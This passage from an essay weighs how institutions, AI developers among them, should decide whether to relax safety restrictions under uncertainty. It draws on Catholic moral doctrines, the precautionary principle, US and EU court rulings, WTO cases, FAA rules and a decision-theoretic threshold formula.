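The five doctrines concern individual conscience, specifically when a person may act without guilt although he might be breaking a law that somebody else made. They do not directly address when an institution should change a rule it wrote itself, and the two situations differ in two large ways.

First, safety restrictions usually protect other people. Even the probabilists did not apply their doctrine where the established rights of others were at stake. According to Catholic Answers, the prevailing view was that a man who is unsure whether he has paid a debt must pay at least a share in proportion to his doubt. The decree of 1679 also condemned the idea that a judge may rule on the less probable opinion. Aleteia (2020) gives the example of a hunter who hears rustling in the woods that may come from a deer or another hunter. He must not shoot,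 even if he has a solidly probable opinion that it is a deer.

Applying tutiorism to every safety restriction would go too far, though the reasoning above seems to imply it. People may drive to work even though driving carries a small chance of killing someone. Hugh O'Connell wrote in a 1962 pamphlet, quoted in Commonweal, that where there is danger to another person's soul or body we must "ordinarily" take the safe side. He allowed exceptions for serious reasons, at least where the danger was of leading someone else into sin. The hunter should hold his fire because killing a man is so much worse than missing a deer. Where the two possible losses are closer in severity, a less demanding standard can be reasonable.

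The second difference is that an institution may be both the author of the rule and the party it binds. That reverses one of the probabilists' arguments. They cited an old maxim of Church law that one should interpret a law against whoever could have stated it more clearly. For an ordinary believer the maxim favors freedom, since he did not write the law. But OpenAI wrote the safety framework that bound it, so the ambiguity that it admitted should count against it. (A council's weight limit binds hauliers who had no part in drafting it, and they can still fairly ask for the benefit of the doubt before the council fines them.)

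Equiprobabilism would also give such an institution a reason to describe its doubts in a convenient way. When the arguments on both sides are equally strong, a company could drop a safeguard by saying it never covered the case, but not by saying it is no longer needed. The Church's code offers some protection against this by requiring interpreters of a doubtful law to consider its purpose and the lawmaker's intention before setting it aside. An official interpretation that narrows a law or explains a doubtful one is not retroactive, and it must be published if it takes the form of law. Under the same rule, a company could not use a new interpretation to excuse what it had already done.

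The theologian Germain Grisez objected to how these schools framed the problem. In *Christian Moral Principles* he accepts a version of equiprobabilism for rules that an authority has made, though his version does not treat cessation separately. For moral matters, he thinks "Am I bound or free?" is the wrong question. A person who finds that one duty does not apply still has others, and has to work out what is right all things considered. The same is true of an institution. Even if OpenAI read its framework correctly, that shows only that the framework did not require the extra safeguards, not that the company was right to omit them.

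Compensationism therefore suits institutions best, although it had the least support among theologians. The probabilists objected that it requires a person with no special reason to act to obey every doubtful law until he is certain that the law does not bind. They held that preserving one's liberty is reason enough. Their objection is fair in a private matter, such as whether to eat supper, but it has much less force when an institution's decision may expose other people to danger. The institution ought to be able to say what it hopes to gain. Similarly, Canon 90 of the Church's law, as canonlaw.ninja reproduces it, forbids granting an exemption without a just and reasonable cause, judged by the circumstances and the importance of the law.

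Equiprobabilism can still serve as a tie-breaker. When the evidence and the stakes are both evenly balanced, an institution would neither impose a new restriction nor lift an old one. But this tie-breaker needs a better justification than possession.

### The precautionary principle

Environmental policy deals with doubt through the *precautionary principle*, whose versions differ almost as much as the Catholic doctrines do. Governments adopted a weak version in the Rio Declaration at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under it, they may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. This rules out one bad argument for doing nothing, but it doesn't specify how much evidence is enough or when to end a measure already in place.

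A strong version of the precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out a risky activity. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists and activists drew up in 1998, does this for activities that threaten health or the environment. Under this standard, an existing restriction would stay in place until its opponents had shown that loosening it is safe, which they could almost never do if they had to rule out every serious harm.

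The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He regards the weak version as sensible but modest, and argues that the strong version is incoherent because restrictions carry risks too. A ban on the insecticide DDT, for example, may protect wildlife but lead to more deaths from malaria. If every activity that might cause serious harm has to stop until someone proves it safe, the restriction has to stop too, so the principle forbids both acting and not acting. Sunstein thinks it seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others.

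The philosopher Daniel Steel argues in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) that a usable version of the precautionary principle must specify how serious the possible harm is, how much must be known about it, and what precaution to take in response. The precaution must also be proportionate, which for Steel means meeting requirements of consistency and efficiency. *Consistency* means that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution must not also recommend against it. *Efficiency* means preferring the least costly of the precautions that pass the consistency test.

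Suppose a drug agency refuses any drug that could, by some plausible mechanism, kill a thousand people. Refusing a drug could also kill a thousand people who needed it, so for many drugs the rule forbids the refusal too. Sunstein's objection is correct about this rule. The agency could fix the problem by requiring stronger evidence of harm before it refuses a drug, or by choosing another precaution, such as approving the drug for the sickest patients and watching for side effects. If the rule doesn't also forbid that precaution, the agency can adopt it without contradicting itself.

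I think this answers the charge of incoherence well, and it gives both sides of a dispute over a restriction something to check. People who defend a biology filter on an AI model because nobody can rule out that it will prevent a disaster must also consider that nobody can rule out that it will delay a cure. They may have a good reply, for example that the filter guards against an engineered pandemic and that slower research would not plausibly lead to a comparable catastrophe. The filter then passes the consistency test, though efficiency still counts against it if a narrower filter would give the same protection.

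However, Steel's method leaves a lot to judgment. Somebody has to decide which harms are serious enough and which mechanisms are plausible enough, and a person who wants a particular answer can adjust both until he gets it. The remedy is to write the conditions down before applying them to the case.

### The reversal test

People may also favor an existing rule simply because it exists, which psychologists and economists call *status quo bias*. In a study published in 1991, Raymond Hartman, Michael Doane and Chi-Keung Woo asked Californian electricity customers to choose between combinations of price and reliability. One group already had a reliable supply and the other had many more power cuts, yet 60.2% of the first group and 58.3% of the second preferred to keep what they had. Fewer than 6% of either group wanted the other group's level of service with a corresponding 30% change in price.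 Some customers may have bought equipment or formed habits to suit their supply, but it is hard to believe that so many in both groups already had the arrangement that was best for them.

Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a check on this bias in *The Reversal Test* (2006). Under their test, anyone who thinks that changing a quantity in either direction would be bad has to explain why the present level is the best one, or at least why no small change would improve on it. If they can't, there is reason to suspect status quo bias. The paper's main example was human intelligence. Many people who oppose raising it with medical technology would also oppose lowering it, and Bostrom and Ord asked why the current average should be just right.

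The test is easy to apply to the bridge. A councillor who opposes a fifteen-tonne limit should say whether he would prefer seven tonnes. If he wouldn't, he needs a reason for ten other than that it has always been ten. A good reason would be "The engineers calculated fourteen, and we subtracted four because drivers misjudge their loads."

Some restrictions have no quantity to vary. For these, we can ask whether we would impose the restriction today, on the present evidence, if it did not already exist. People who would not impose it but also refuse to lift it should explain why. This is awkward for equiprobabilism, which recommends keeping an existing restriction but not imposing a new one when the doubt is equal.

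Bostrom and Ord also describe a *double reversal test*. Suppose that the only other bridge in the district closes, and the council raises its own limit to fifteen tonnes so that the shops can still get deliveries. A year later the other bridge reopens. If the council would not want to go back to ten, it probably had good reason to choose fifteen in the first place, and familiarity may have held it back. The inference is weaker if the year of heavy traffic also taught the engineers something about the bridge, because the council has then gained new evidence as well as grown used to the higher limit.

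A restriction that fails either test may still be justified. Bostrom and Ord accept that the burdens of a transition, or the risks of an unfamiliar state of affairs, can justify keeping the status quo. The tests only require people to state such reasons so that others can judge how strong they are.

### What an existing rule has in its favor

People who have relied on a restriction can be worse off when it is removed, even if it should never have existed. Parents may have let their children walk to school along the bridge road because no heavy lorries used it. Their reliance is a reason for the council to announce the change early and perhaps to build a pavement first. It is a weaker reason to keep the limit forever, and it doesn't count if nobody relied on the limit.

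An old rule may also reflect experience that nobody wrote down. If people have adjusted it after each accident for fifty years, its details may be sound even where nobody can now explain them, which is the sensible part of Chesterton's argument about the fence. But this holds only if people had relevant experience and used it to correct the rule. Anthropic's two-month-old biology filter therefore deserved much less deference on this ground than an aviation rule based on decades of accident reports.

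Finally, changing rules often does harm in itself. Thomas Aquinas argued in the thirteenth century, in *Question 97. Change in laws* (New Advent), that people obey laws largely out of custom, so every change weakens the habit of obedience. He concluded that a law should be changed only if the new one brings a very great and evident benefit, or if the case is extremely urgent because the old law is clearly unjust or its observance is very harmful.

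Aquinas did not apply this to the practical arts. He thought people should adopt any improvement in a technique as soon as they find it, because a technique works whether or not anyone is used to it. Many AI restrictions are closer to techniques than to laws. A safety classifier's effectiveness does not depend on habit, so its developer can replace it with a better version after testing. Habit does matter for the staff who decide when to switch the classifier off. If their instructions change every month, they may reasonably conclude that the current ones are not very important.

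## What courts and regulators require before a safety rule is relaxed

Theologians could go on disagreeing about a doubtful law, but a court has to give judgment even when the evidence is poor. Legal systems have therefore settled on a few standards of proof. American courts mainly use three:

- *Preponderance of the evidence*, the usual standard in civil cases, means that a claim is more likely true than not.
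- *Clear and convincing evidence* is stricter. It applies, for example, when a state wants to end a parent's rights over a child, and the Supreme Court has described it as evidence that makes a claim "highly probable".
- *Beyond reasonable doubt* is the standard for criminal convictions.

Courts attach no official percentages to these standards of proof. In 1978 Jack Weinstein, a federal trial judge in New York, asked his colleagues what probability they associated with proof beyond reasonable doubt, and their answers ranged from 76% to 95%. An institution that borrows one of these standards should therefore describe the kind of evidence that would meet it, since people can honestly differ by almost twenty percentage points about what the same words require.

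Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, judges set aside a regulator's decision if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious". They usually check whether the agency looked at the evidence and gave a reason that connects it to the decision, not whether the decision was right.

Courts used to require very little of agencies. *The Brave New World of Administrative Law* (Wildermuth, 2026) describes a 1935 case about Oregon's standards for fruit and vegetable containers. The Supreme Court upheld the standards without any findings from the agency, because it could imagine facts that would justify them. From the 1960s on, judges began to demand real explanations from agencies because they worried that industries had captured their regulators.

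### Seatbelts and substantial uncertainty

The leading American decision on withdrawing a safety rule is the Supreme Court's *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983). The rule in the case required *passive restraints*, which protect people without any action on their part. Regulators turned to them because too few Americans wore seatbelts. In 1977 the Department of Transportation required all new cars by model year 1984 to have either airbags or automatic belts, which stay attached to the door and close around the passenger. Its safety agency, NHTSA, estimated that passive restraints could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year.

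In 1981, under a new president and with the car industry in trouble, NHTSA withdrew the requirement before any manufacturer had to comply. The agency still thought the technology worked, but it had expected airbags in 60% of new cars, and manufacturers now planned to put automatic belts in about 99%. Owners could easily detach most of these belts and leave them detached. NHTSA said it could no longer reliably predict even a five-percentage-point rise in belt use, and that a billion dollars was too much to spend on such a doubtful benefit. Insurance companies sued to challenge the withdrawal.

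The manufacturers wanted the Court to treat the withdrawal like a decision not to regulate in the first place, which judges barely review, but the Court refused. A settled rule reflects the agency's informed judgment about how to carry out the law, so there is a presumption against changes that the agency's own record does not justify. The Court also rejected the manufacturers' view that any presumption should be against safety regulation.

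All nine justices agreed that NHTSA had made a serious mistake by not addressing an obvious alternative in its explanation. If detachable belts didn't work, the agency could stop accepting them and require airbags, which it still considered effective. Lawyers later suggested reasons for rejecting this option, such as the difficulty of fitting airbags in small cars, but the Court would not consider reasons that the agency had not given at the time.

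The justices split five to four over the belts. The government and the industry argued that "substantial uncertainty" about whether a rule will work is enough to justify rescinding it. The majority agreed in part, saying that an agency may revoke a standard because of serious uncertainty, even without direct evidence for its conclusion, if the record supports the decision and the agency explains it. But merely reciting "substantial uncertainty" is not an explanation. The agency has to address the evidence it has, and generally has to explain why it is acting before looking for more.

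NHTSA did have some evidence. Surveys of Volkswagen Rabbits found that people used 34% of the manual belts and 84% of the automatic ones. NHTSA discounted the surveys because those cars would not start with the belt detached, and because the people who had bought them were not typical drivers. The majority left that judgment to the agency. (General Motors had removed the starting device from its 1980 Chevettes, and belt use in those was still 70%, compared with 31% for manual belts.)

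However, throwing out the surveys left NHTSA with no evidence either way, which is different from evidence that the belts would fail. NHTSA had also missed that a driver has to fasten a manual belt on every trip, while an automatic belt keeps working until somebody detaches it. Its own research had found that many people went without belts because they forgot or found them a nuisance, and such people would tend not to bother detaching an automatic belt.

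Justice Rehnquist, writing for the four dissenters on this point, thought NHTSA had explained its decision adequately. It had conceded that belt use would rise a little and judged that the gain was not worth the cost. He also called the election of a new president "a perfectly reasonable basis" for an agency to reappraise costs and benefits. He was right that how much to pay for a small gain in safety is partly a political question. But NHTSA's cost argument also depended on how many drivers would leave their belts attached, and an election provides no evidence about that.

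The Court sent the matter back to NHTSA for a better-reasoned decision, without ordering anyone to install airbags. In a footnote, it added that the agency had sufficient justification to suspend the requirement in the meantime, though not to rescind it, so the same weak evidence could support a temporary step but not a permanent one. According to a later Justice Department brief, the standard was reissued in 1984 with passive restraints included. The requirement would lapse if states with two-thirds of the population passed seatbelt laws by 1989.

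### Does a new policy have to be better than the old one?

*F.C.C. v. Fox Television Stations, Inc* (2009), a Supreme Court case, concerned a rule that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had made stricter. The FCC polices indecent language on American television, and for years it allowed a single stray expletive. In 2004, after the singer Bono swore at an awards ceremony, it announced that one expletive could break the rule. It then ruled against two earlier Fox broadcasts but imposed no fine.

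An appeals court said the FCC had to explain why its original reasons no longer settled the matter and why the new policy served the law at least as well as the old. The Supreme Court, again by five votes to four, held that the FCC didn't have to show this much. An agency must normally show that it knows it is changing position, and it must have good reasons for the new policy, but it doesn't have to convince a court that these are better than the reasons for the old one.

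An agency must explain a policy change in more detail in some cases, for instance when the new policy rests on facts that contradict its earlier findings, or when people have seriously relied on the old policy. The Court said that change alone does not trigger this duty. The agency has to explain why it is disregarding the earlier findings or people's reliance on the old policy.

The FCC had no studies showing that a stray expletive harms children. The Court excused this because nobody could run an experiment that exposed some children to indecent broadcasts for years and shielded others from all of them. The Court considered it enough to know that children copy what they hear. It contrasted this with the seatbelt case, which it cited as an example of a case where an agency "can readily" obtain the data.

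This distinction is sensible but easy to abuse, because an agency that would rather not know the answer can always say the evidence is unobtainable. Usually some of it can be obtained, and the agency should be excused only from gathering the rest. For example, nobody can ethically test whether an AI model would help a real terrorist, but a developer can test whether it helps volunteers with a harmless laboratory task of similar difficulty.

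### What an agency with weak evidence has to do

Taken together, the two decisions require an American agency that wants to relax a safety rule to do roughly the following:

1. Say openly that it is changing the rule.
2. Find the factual claims that supported the old rule and explain why it no longer accepts them, or why they no longer matter.
3. Go through the evidence it has, including the evidence against its decision, and explain how it gets from there to its conclusion.
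4. Explain why it is not waiting for more evidence. "Nobody can get it" is a good reason if true, and "we would have to run a survey" usually isn't.
5. Consider obvious alternatives that the existing rule already contains, such as keeping the part that works. It need not consider every alternative that anyone can think of.
6. Take account of people who have seriously relied on the old rule.

An agency can meet these requirements without proving that the relaxation is safe, or even probably safe. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a relaxation has a 70% chance of doing no serious harm. A court might well uphold an agency that relaxed the rule and another that kept it, provided that each gave good reasons and the law behind the rule allowed both choices. Courts therefore reject badly reasoned decisions but don't set a threshold for the evidence. An agency still has to get that threshold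 from its statute or from its own weighing of the two errors.

### Rulings since 2009

Later decisions have mostly kept these requirements. In 2020 the Supreme Court blocked the government's attempt to end DACA, a program that protected from deportation people who were brought to the country as children. The Court said that even if the program was unlawful, the government should have considered how many people had come to rely on it and whether to phase it out.

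In April 2025, the Court unanimously restated the test in a case about flavored e-cigarettes. SCOTUSblog quotes Justice Alito as writing that agencies may change position if they "provide a reasoned explanation for the change", show that they know they are changing, and consider serious reliance. The Court also narrowed what counts as reliance by excluding a company's belief about how an agency will use its enforcement discretion, according to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Upholds FDA's Denial Of Marketing Authorization For Flavored E-Cigarettes* (2025).

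What courts require has changed mainly for new readings of statutes. In 2024 the Supreme Court stopped deferring to agencies' interpretations of ambiguous laws, so judges now decide for themselves what a law means. Yale Journal on Regulation's *The Change-in-Position Doctrine After Centro de Trabajadores (D.C. Cir.)* discusses a 2026 appeals court ruling that, as a result, an agency doesn't have to explain why it abandoned its old reading if the court finds that the statute clearly supports the new one. The piece, whose author works for an advocacy group that promotes such challenges, argues that the ruling does not affect policy choices. That seems right, because the court limited its point to statutory interpretation.

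But this gives an agency a reason to present a change of policy as a correction of the law. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried this with its limit on soot. In 2024 it lowered the limit from 12 micrograms per cubic meter of air to 9, which it estimated would prevent 4,500 premature deaths. Under the next president, it asked a court to strike down the rule, arguing that its previous leaders had exceeded their authority and wrongly ignored costs. According to AP (2026), the court ruled unanimously in June 2026 that these arguments "lack merit", and the stricter limit stayed in place. If the EPA still wants a looser limit, it will have to change the rule itself and defend the change.

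How closely judges review an agency's reasoning also varies a great deal. Wildermuth quotes two legal scholars who call the duty from the seatbelt case only "a modest burden of explanation", and notes that others think it flexible enough for judges to follow their politics. In September 2026, after a much closer review, another appeals court struck down an EPA rule that had banned most uses of methylene chloride, a common solvent. National Law Review's *Fifth Circuit Vacates EPA's Methylene-Chloride Risk-Management Rule Under TSCA* (2026) reports that the court faulted the EPA for judging all uses of the chemical together, for assuming that workers wear no protective equipment, and for not properly considering alternatives. The ruling depended partly on the wording of the chemicals law. Even so, a court can strike down a poorly supported restriction without anyone having to show that removing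 it would be safe.

### Rockets and the equivalent level of safety

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial space launches in the United States, asks for stronger proof from a company that departs from a rule than from one that follows it. Under FAA's *Equivalent level of safety* (2020), an applicant must meet every requirement unless it "clearly and convincingly demonstrates" that another approach provides an equivalent level of safety. That was still the wording for launch licenses in May 2025, and the FAA rules for launch sites used the same phrase in June 2026. (An executive order of August 2025 told the Transportation Department to reconsider the launch-license rules, so applicants should check the current text.)

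A company that follows the rule has less to prove than one that proposes an alternative. The space lawyer Laura Montgomery explains in Ground Based Space Matters' *Equivalent Level of Safety but with Higher Burden of Demonstration* (2018) that it only has to show compliance by a preponderance of the evidence. Suppose a rule requires two radio links for destroying a rocket that strays off course, and a company wants to replace one with an onboard computer. If the FAA's engineers think the computer is probably just as safe but have real doubts, the company has to install the second link.

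There is a good argument for this difference. The written requirement has been through public comment and years of use, while the alternative comes from a company that wants to save money and knows more about its own design than the FAA does. But a new method rarely has much of a record, so a strict standard can keep an inferior method in use. The FAA reduces this problem by accepting a technical argument as proof and by defining "equivalent" as approximately equal. Its *Updates to Rulemaking and Waiver Procedures* (2018) also opened the option of proposing an alternative to many more applicants.

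No applicant can use this option to escape the main limits on public risk, such as the cap of one expected casualty per 10,000 launches. Equivalence lets a company choose another way of reaching the target, but the target stays where it is. The test therefore suits an AI developer that replaces a crude filter with a more accurate one and claims that the new filter stops just as much harm. A developer that thinks the old filter was stricter than necessary is proposing to accept a little more risk, and needs a different argument. (The US nuclear regulator has numerical criteria for changes of that kind.)

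### Restrictions that must be re-examined

The World Trade Organization's SPS Agreement covers *sanitary and phytosanitary* measures, which protect human, animal and plant health. Governments normally need scientific evidence for such measures. When the evidence is insufficient, Article 5.7 lets a government adopt a provisional measure based on the information available, but the government must seek the missing information and review the measure "within a reasonable period of time".

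In 1999, Japan lost a dispute with the United States over the tests it required before admitting imported fruit and nuts. It kept out American produce that might carry the codling moth, an orchard pest, unless the exporter could show that fumigation killed the insect. It also required separate tests for each variety, so a treatment that worked on one kind of apple had to be tested again on the next. The United States complained that nobody had shown variety made any difference.

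The WTO's Appellate Body found that Japan had not looked for evidence on that question, although such evidence would have been relatively easy to collect. Japan also had not reviewed the requirement in the four years since the agreement took effect. Article 5.7 therefore did not protect the requirement. The United States did not have to prove that variety never matters.

Japan lost another WTO case in 2003, over import restrictions meant to keep out fire blight, a bacterial disease of apple trees. The Appellate Body held that Article 5.7, which allows provisional measures, applies when there is too little evidence to assess a risk adequately, and that scientific uncertainty alone is not enough. Scientists had studied fire blight for many years, and their work indicated that ripe, healthy-looking apples were very unlikely to spread it. Some doubt always remains, so if any doubt were enough,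 a government could keep a provisional measure indefinitely.

Article 5.7 sets no deadline, however, and a restriction can stay if the government searches honestly and still finds too little evidence. WTO panels have also disagreed about who bears the burden of proof on whether a government has met the article's conditions. The panel in the fire blight case placed it on Japan, but a panel in a 2006 case about genetically modified crops placed it on the countries complaining about Europe's restrictions.

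### Precaution in the EU courts

The European Commission published similar guidance for precautionary measures in 2000. Garnett and Parsons (2017) list its conditions in *Multi-Case Review of the Application of the Precautionary Principle*. Among other things, a measure should be proportionate, take account of the costs and benefits of acting and not acting, and be open to review when new data arrive. The authority should also be able to assign responsibility for producing the missing evidence. Garnett and Parsons examined 15 laws and judicial decisions and found that legislators did not follow the guidance consistently. Judges did better and generally required plausible evidence of a hazard.

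In 2002, Pfizer lost a court challenge to the EU's ban on using its antibiotic virginiamycin to make farm animals grow faster. The EU feared that resistant bacteria would spread to people, although its own scientific committee saw no immediate risk. The court held that authorities can act without proof of harm, but not on a purely hypothetical risk. If they reject their scientists' advice, they must give reasons of comparable scientific quality.

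Two judgments from the same day in 2018 show that a restriction can be overturned on procedure. The EU's General Court upheld restrictions on three pesticides suspected of harming bees. Because the Commission had previously approved these pesticides, it had to produce solid evidence that raised reasonable doubt about their safety, but it didn't have to resolve that doubt. The court annulled most of the restrictions on a fourth pesticide, fipronil, because the Commission had not assessed what the restrictions would cost or what would happen if it didn't impose them.

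EU judges have also ruled on a decision to relax a safety rule. After the BSE (mad cow disease) epidemic, EU rules required farmers to kill animals in flocks where scrapie, a related disease of sheep and goats, had appeared. In 2007 and 2008 the Commission allowed farmers to keep such flocks under certain conditions, and to sell meat from animals that tested negative. France objected that the tests were unreliable. Scientists had found no link between scrapie and human disease, but they could not rule one out.

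A judge suspended the main changes during the case. In 2011 the General Court ruled against France, and the EU's highest court agreed in 2013. The General Court reasoned that authorities should amend the rules when new information changes their view of a risk or shows that milder measures can contain it. It asked only whether the Commission had made a manifest error, and found none. Unlike NHTSA, the Commission had obtained expert opinions on the exact point in doubt and had answered them.

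The table compares these arrangements but leaves out the EU's AI Act, which has its own test for removing a use from its high-risk list.

| Situation | Who bears the burden | Standard | If the evidence stays inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| US agency relaxes a safety rule | The agency must explain itself; a challenger must show that the explanation is inadequate | Good reasons, connected to the available evidence | The agency may relax the rule if it explains why it isn't waiting |
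| Company departs from an FAA launch rule | The company | Clear and convincing proof of equivalent safety | The company must follow the rule as written |
| Government keeps a provisional measure under Article 5.7 | The government must seek evidence and review the measure; panels disagree about who must prove this in a dispute | Some relevant information at the start, then a genuine search for more | The restriction stays only while the government keeps looking and reviewing |
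| EU authority imposes a precaution | The authority | Plausible scientific grounds, more than a hypothesis | The restriction can stay, subject to review |
| EU authority relaxes a precaution | The authority must justify the change; a challenger must show a manifest error | New information that changes the view of the risk or supports milder measures | The relaxation can stand |

An institution choosing among these designs should ask who can most easily get the missing evidence. The FAA puts the burden on the company because the company built the rocket, while Article 5.7 requires the government to look for evidence because the government wants to keep the restriction. An AI developer that restricts its own model is in both positions, since it wrote the filter and controls most of the data on what the filter stops. It is fair to ask the developer to justify loosening the filter and to keep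 checking whether the remaining parts are still needed.

Such a developer would be mistaken, though, to adopt the American "good reasons" standard without an independent judge to apply it. NHTSA also thought its reasons were good. The standard worked because the insurers could challenge the agency in court, where judges with no stake in the car industry read the explanation and noticed that it never mentioned airbags.

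## Setting the threshold from the costs of error

A court can make an agency explain why it relaxed a rule, but the agency still has to decide how sure it needs to be before relaxing one. That depends on how much harm it would do to relax the rule wrongly or to keep it unnecessarily. A council might reasonably raise a bridge's weight limit when it is 70% sure the bridge can take the extra weight if the worst possible result is a cracked kerb, but even 98% may not be enough if a bus could fall into the river.

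Let *p* be the probability that relaxing the restriction is safe. Let *B* be the benefit of relaxing it if it is safe, and *H* the net harm if it isn't, both compared with keeping the restriction. Relaxing gains *B* with probability *p* and loses *H* with probability 1 − *p*, so on average it does more good than harm when

*pB* > (1 − *p*)*H*

Solving for *p* gives the threshold:

*p* > *H* / (*H* + *B*)

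Only the ratio of *H* to *B* matters, so nobody has to express either one in money.

| Harm if unsafe, as a multiple of the benefit if safe (*H*/*B*) | Relax only if *p* is above |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.75 |
| 19 | 0.95 |
| 99 | 0.99 |

The formula also gives the ratio of harm to benefit that a threshold implies. Someone who insists on 95% certainty is treating the harm as 19 times the benefit, and it is fair to ask whether they believe that. A relaxation that is 70% likely to be safe meets the threshold only if the harm is less than about 2.3 times the benefit.

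### Where the formula comes from

The American law professor John Kaplan worked out a threshold of this kind for trials in 1968. He thought a court should convict when the expected cost of acquitting is greater than the expected cost of convicting (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Legal Concept of Evidence*). The encyclopedia's *Legal Probabilism* shows that if convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the court needs a probability of guilt above 90%. In a civil case, it adds, the two mistakes are usually about equally bad, which gives the familiar "more likely than not" standard.

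Legal scholars have raised several objections to Kaplan's approach, most of which also matter outside the courtroom. Lillquist pointed out in 2002 that Kaplan counted the costs of mistakes but not the value of correct verdicts. The formula above avoids this problem because *B* and *H* are differences between relaxing and keeping the restriction, but only if the estimates follow that definition. For example, if a rival's product already lets people do the same dangerous thing, *H* includes only the harm that this relaxation adds.

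Another objection is that the threshold moves with the stakes, so two defendants could face different standards of proof. Ronald Dworkin argued that people have a right to consistent weighting of the moral harm of a wrongful conviction. A safety threshold should move with the stakes, since a submerged bus is a more serious harm than a cracked kerb. But Dworkin's point still applies to the people who bear the risk, so a company shouldn't count an injury to an outsider as less serious when the product is more profitable.

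Picinali objected in 2013 that the costs of a mistake are reasons for acting but can't be reasons for believing that someone is guilty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the costs can set the threshold while the evidence alone determines whether a case reaches it. That is a good rule for institutions too. Whoever estimates *p* should not also adjust *H* and *B*, and the institution should write down the ratio before the test results arrive, as it should with Steel's conditions for a precaution.

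A threshold also doesn't determine how many errors of each kind an institution will make. Suppose it requires 95% and receives twenty proposals, each 94% likely to be safe. It refuses all twenty, and about nineteen of the restrictions it keeps are needless. Refusing is still the better choice if the harm is 19 times the benefit *B*, because accepting all twenty would, on average, gain about 19*B* from the safe ones and lose about 23*B* from the dangerous ones.

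Decisions that each meet a reasonable threshold can together carry a large risk. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 13 Kaplan, “Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process”*, a set of teaching notes, recommends considering what happens when a court applies the same rule repeatedly. A developer that makes fifty independent relaxations, each 99% likely to be safe, has about a 40% chance of getting at least one wrong. If the harms are moderate, the benefits of the other relaxations can outweigh them. If a single mistake could be a disaster, the developer needs a limit on the total risk as well as a threshold for each decision.

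### What a significance test leaves out

Safety studies usually report whether a result is "statistically significant", which does not establish whether *p* is above the threshold. A researcher testing a pesticide normally starts by assuming that it is harmless, and rejects that assumption only when the data would be very unlikely if the pesticide were harmless. By convention, the researcher accepts a 5% or 1% chance of a false alarm. This convention does not limit the chance of missing a real harm, which depends on the size of the study and of the effect.

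The economist Talbot Page criticized this practice in 1978. As Adelman describes his argument in *Harmonizing Methods of Scientific Inference With the Precautionary Principle*, wrongly clearing a chemical may cause a catastrophe, while wrongly restricting it sacrifices only its modest benefits. The standard test therefore limits the less harmful error and leaves the more harmful one uncontrolled. According to the National Academies, Page's analysis favored balancing the costs of both errors over trying to avoid only one.

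Suppose a relaxation is 90% likely to be safe, and a small study has a 5% chance of a false alarm and only a 20% chance of detecting a real danger. If the study finds nothing significant, the probability of safety rises only from 90% to about 91%, because the study would probably have found nothing in either case. Adelman notes that people often confuse significance levels with standards of proof, as a federal appeals court did in 1976 when it took a 95% confidence level to mean that a fact was at least 95% certain.

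His own suggestion is *equivalence testing*, which reverses the starting assumption. The researcher assumes that the pesticide is harmful by more than some stated amount, and the data have to overturn that assumption. This limits the chance of wrongly declaring the pesticide safe, which suits a case where *H* is much larger than *B*. The test still doesn't produce a value for *p*, and somebody has to choose how much harm counts.

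That choice shows that Page's argument and the threshold formula are simplified, since both treat a thing as either safe or dangerous. The National Academies point out that chemicals vary in potency and that regulators set exposure limits instead of simply allowing or banning them. When there are several possible levels of harm, the decision-maker can multiply each by its probability and add the results. A limit of twelve tonnes may also be worth having when a limit of fifteen isn't.

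### When a trial is worth running

An institution can relax a restriction for a few people first and see what happens, whereas a court usually has to find for one side or the other.

If *B* = 1, *H* = 99 and *p* = 0.97, the threshold is 0.99, so the evidence is too weak to justify relaxing the restriction. Relaxing it at once would have an expected value of 0.97 × 1 − 0.03 × 99 = −2.00, while keeping it has a value of 0.

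Now suppose the institution can run a trial that exposes it to 1% of the benefit and 1% of the harm. If the relaxation is dangerous, the trial reveals this 90% of the time. If it is safe, the trial never raises a false alarm. The institution relaxes fully after a clean result and otherwise puts the restriction back. The value of this plan has three parts:

- The trial itself is worth 1% of −2.00, or −0.02.
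- There is a 97% chance that the relaxation is safe, and the institution then gains the remaining 0.99 of the benefit. This adds about 0.96.
- There is a 0.3% chance that the relaxation is dangerous and the trial misses it. The institution then suffers the remaining 98 units of harm, which subtracts about 0.29.

The total is about +0.65. A clean result also raises the probability of safety from 0.97 to about 0.997, which is above the threshold.

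The plan depends heavily on the detection rate:

| Plan | Probability of safety after a clean result | Average value of the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the restriction | no trial | 0 |
| Relax at once | no trial | −2.00 |
| Trial that detects 90% of dangers, then relax if clean | 0.997 | +0.65 |
| Trial that detects 68% | 0.990 | about 0 |
| Trial that detects 50% | 0.985 | −0.53 |

With 50% detection, a clean result still leaves the probability below 0.99. An institution that followed the formula would therefore keep the restriction whatever the result, and the trial would have added a small risk without affecting the decision. Relaxing the restriction anyway because the trial went well would, on average, do more harm than good.

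With these stakes, a trial that detects 90% of dangers is worth running whenever *p* is above about 0.92, compared with 0.99 for relaxing the restriction at once. Evidence too weak to justify relaxing the restriction can therefore justify a trial, provided that the trial would reveal the danger.

That condition is difficult to meet. If full relaxation would cause ten incidents a year, a 1% trial lasting a year would most likely produce none. A good trial therefore needs a more sensitive way to detect danger than waiting for accidents, such as strain gauges on the bridge or a team that tries to misuse the system. If the trial wrongly flagged a safe relaxation 10% of the time, these false alarms would reduce the plan's value from +0.65 to about +0.55. The example also assumes that the trial is free and that nothing is lost while waiting for its results.

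### What irreversibility changes

The trial also works only if the institution can stop the harm after it finds the danger. In the example with 90% detection, the plan is no longer worthwhile if the trial exposes the institution to more than about a quarter of the total benefit and harm.

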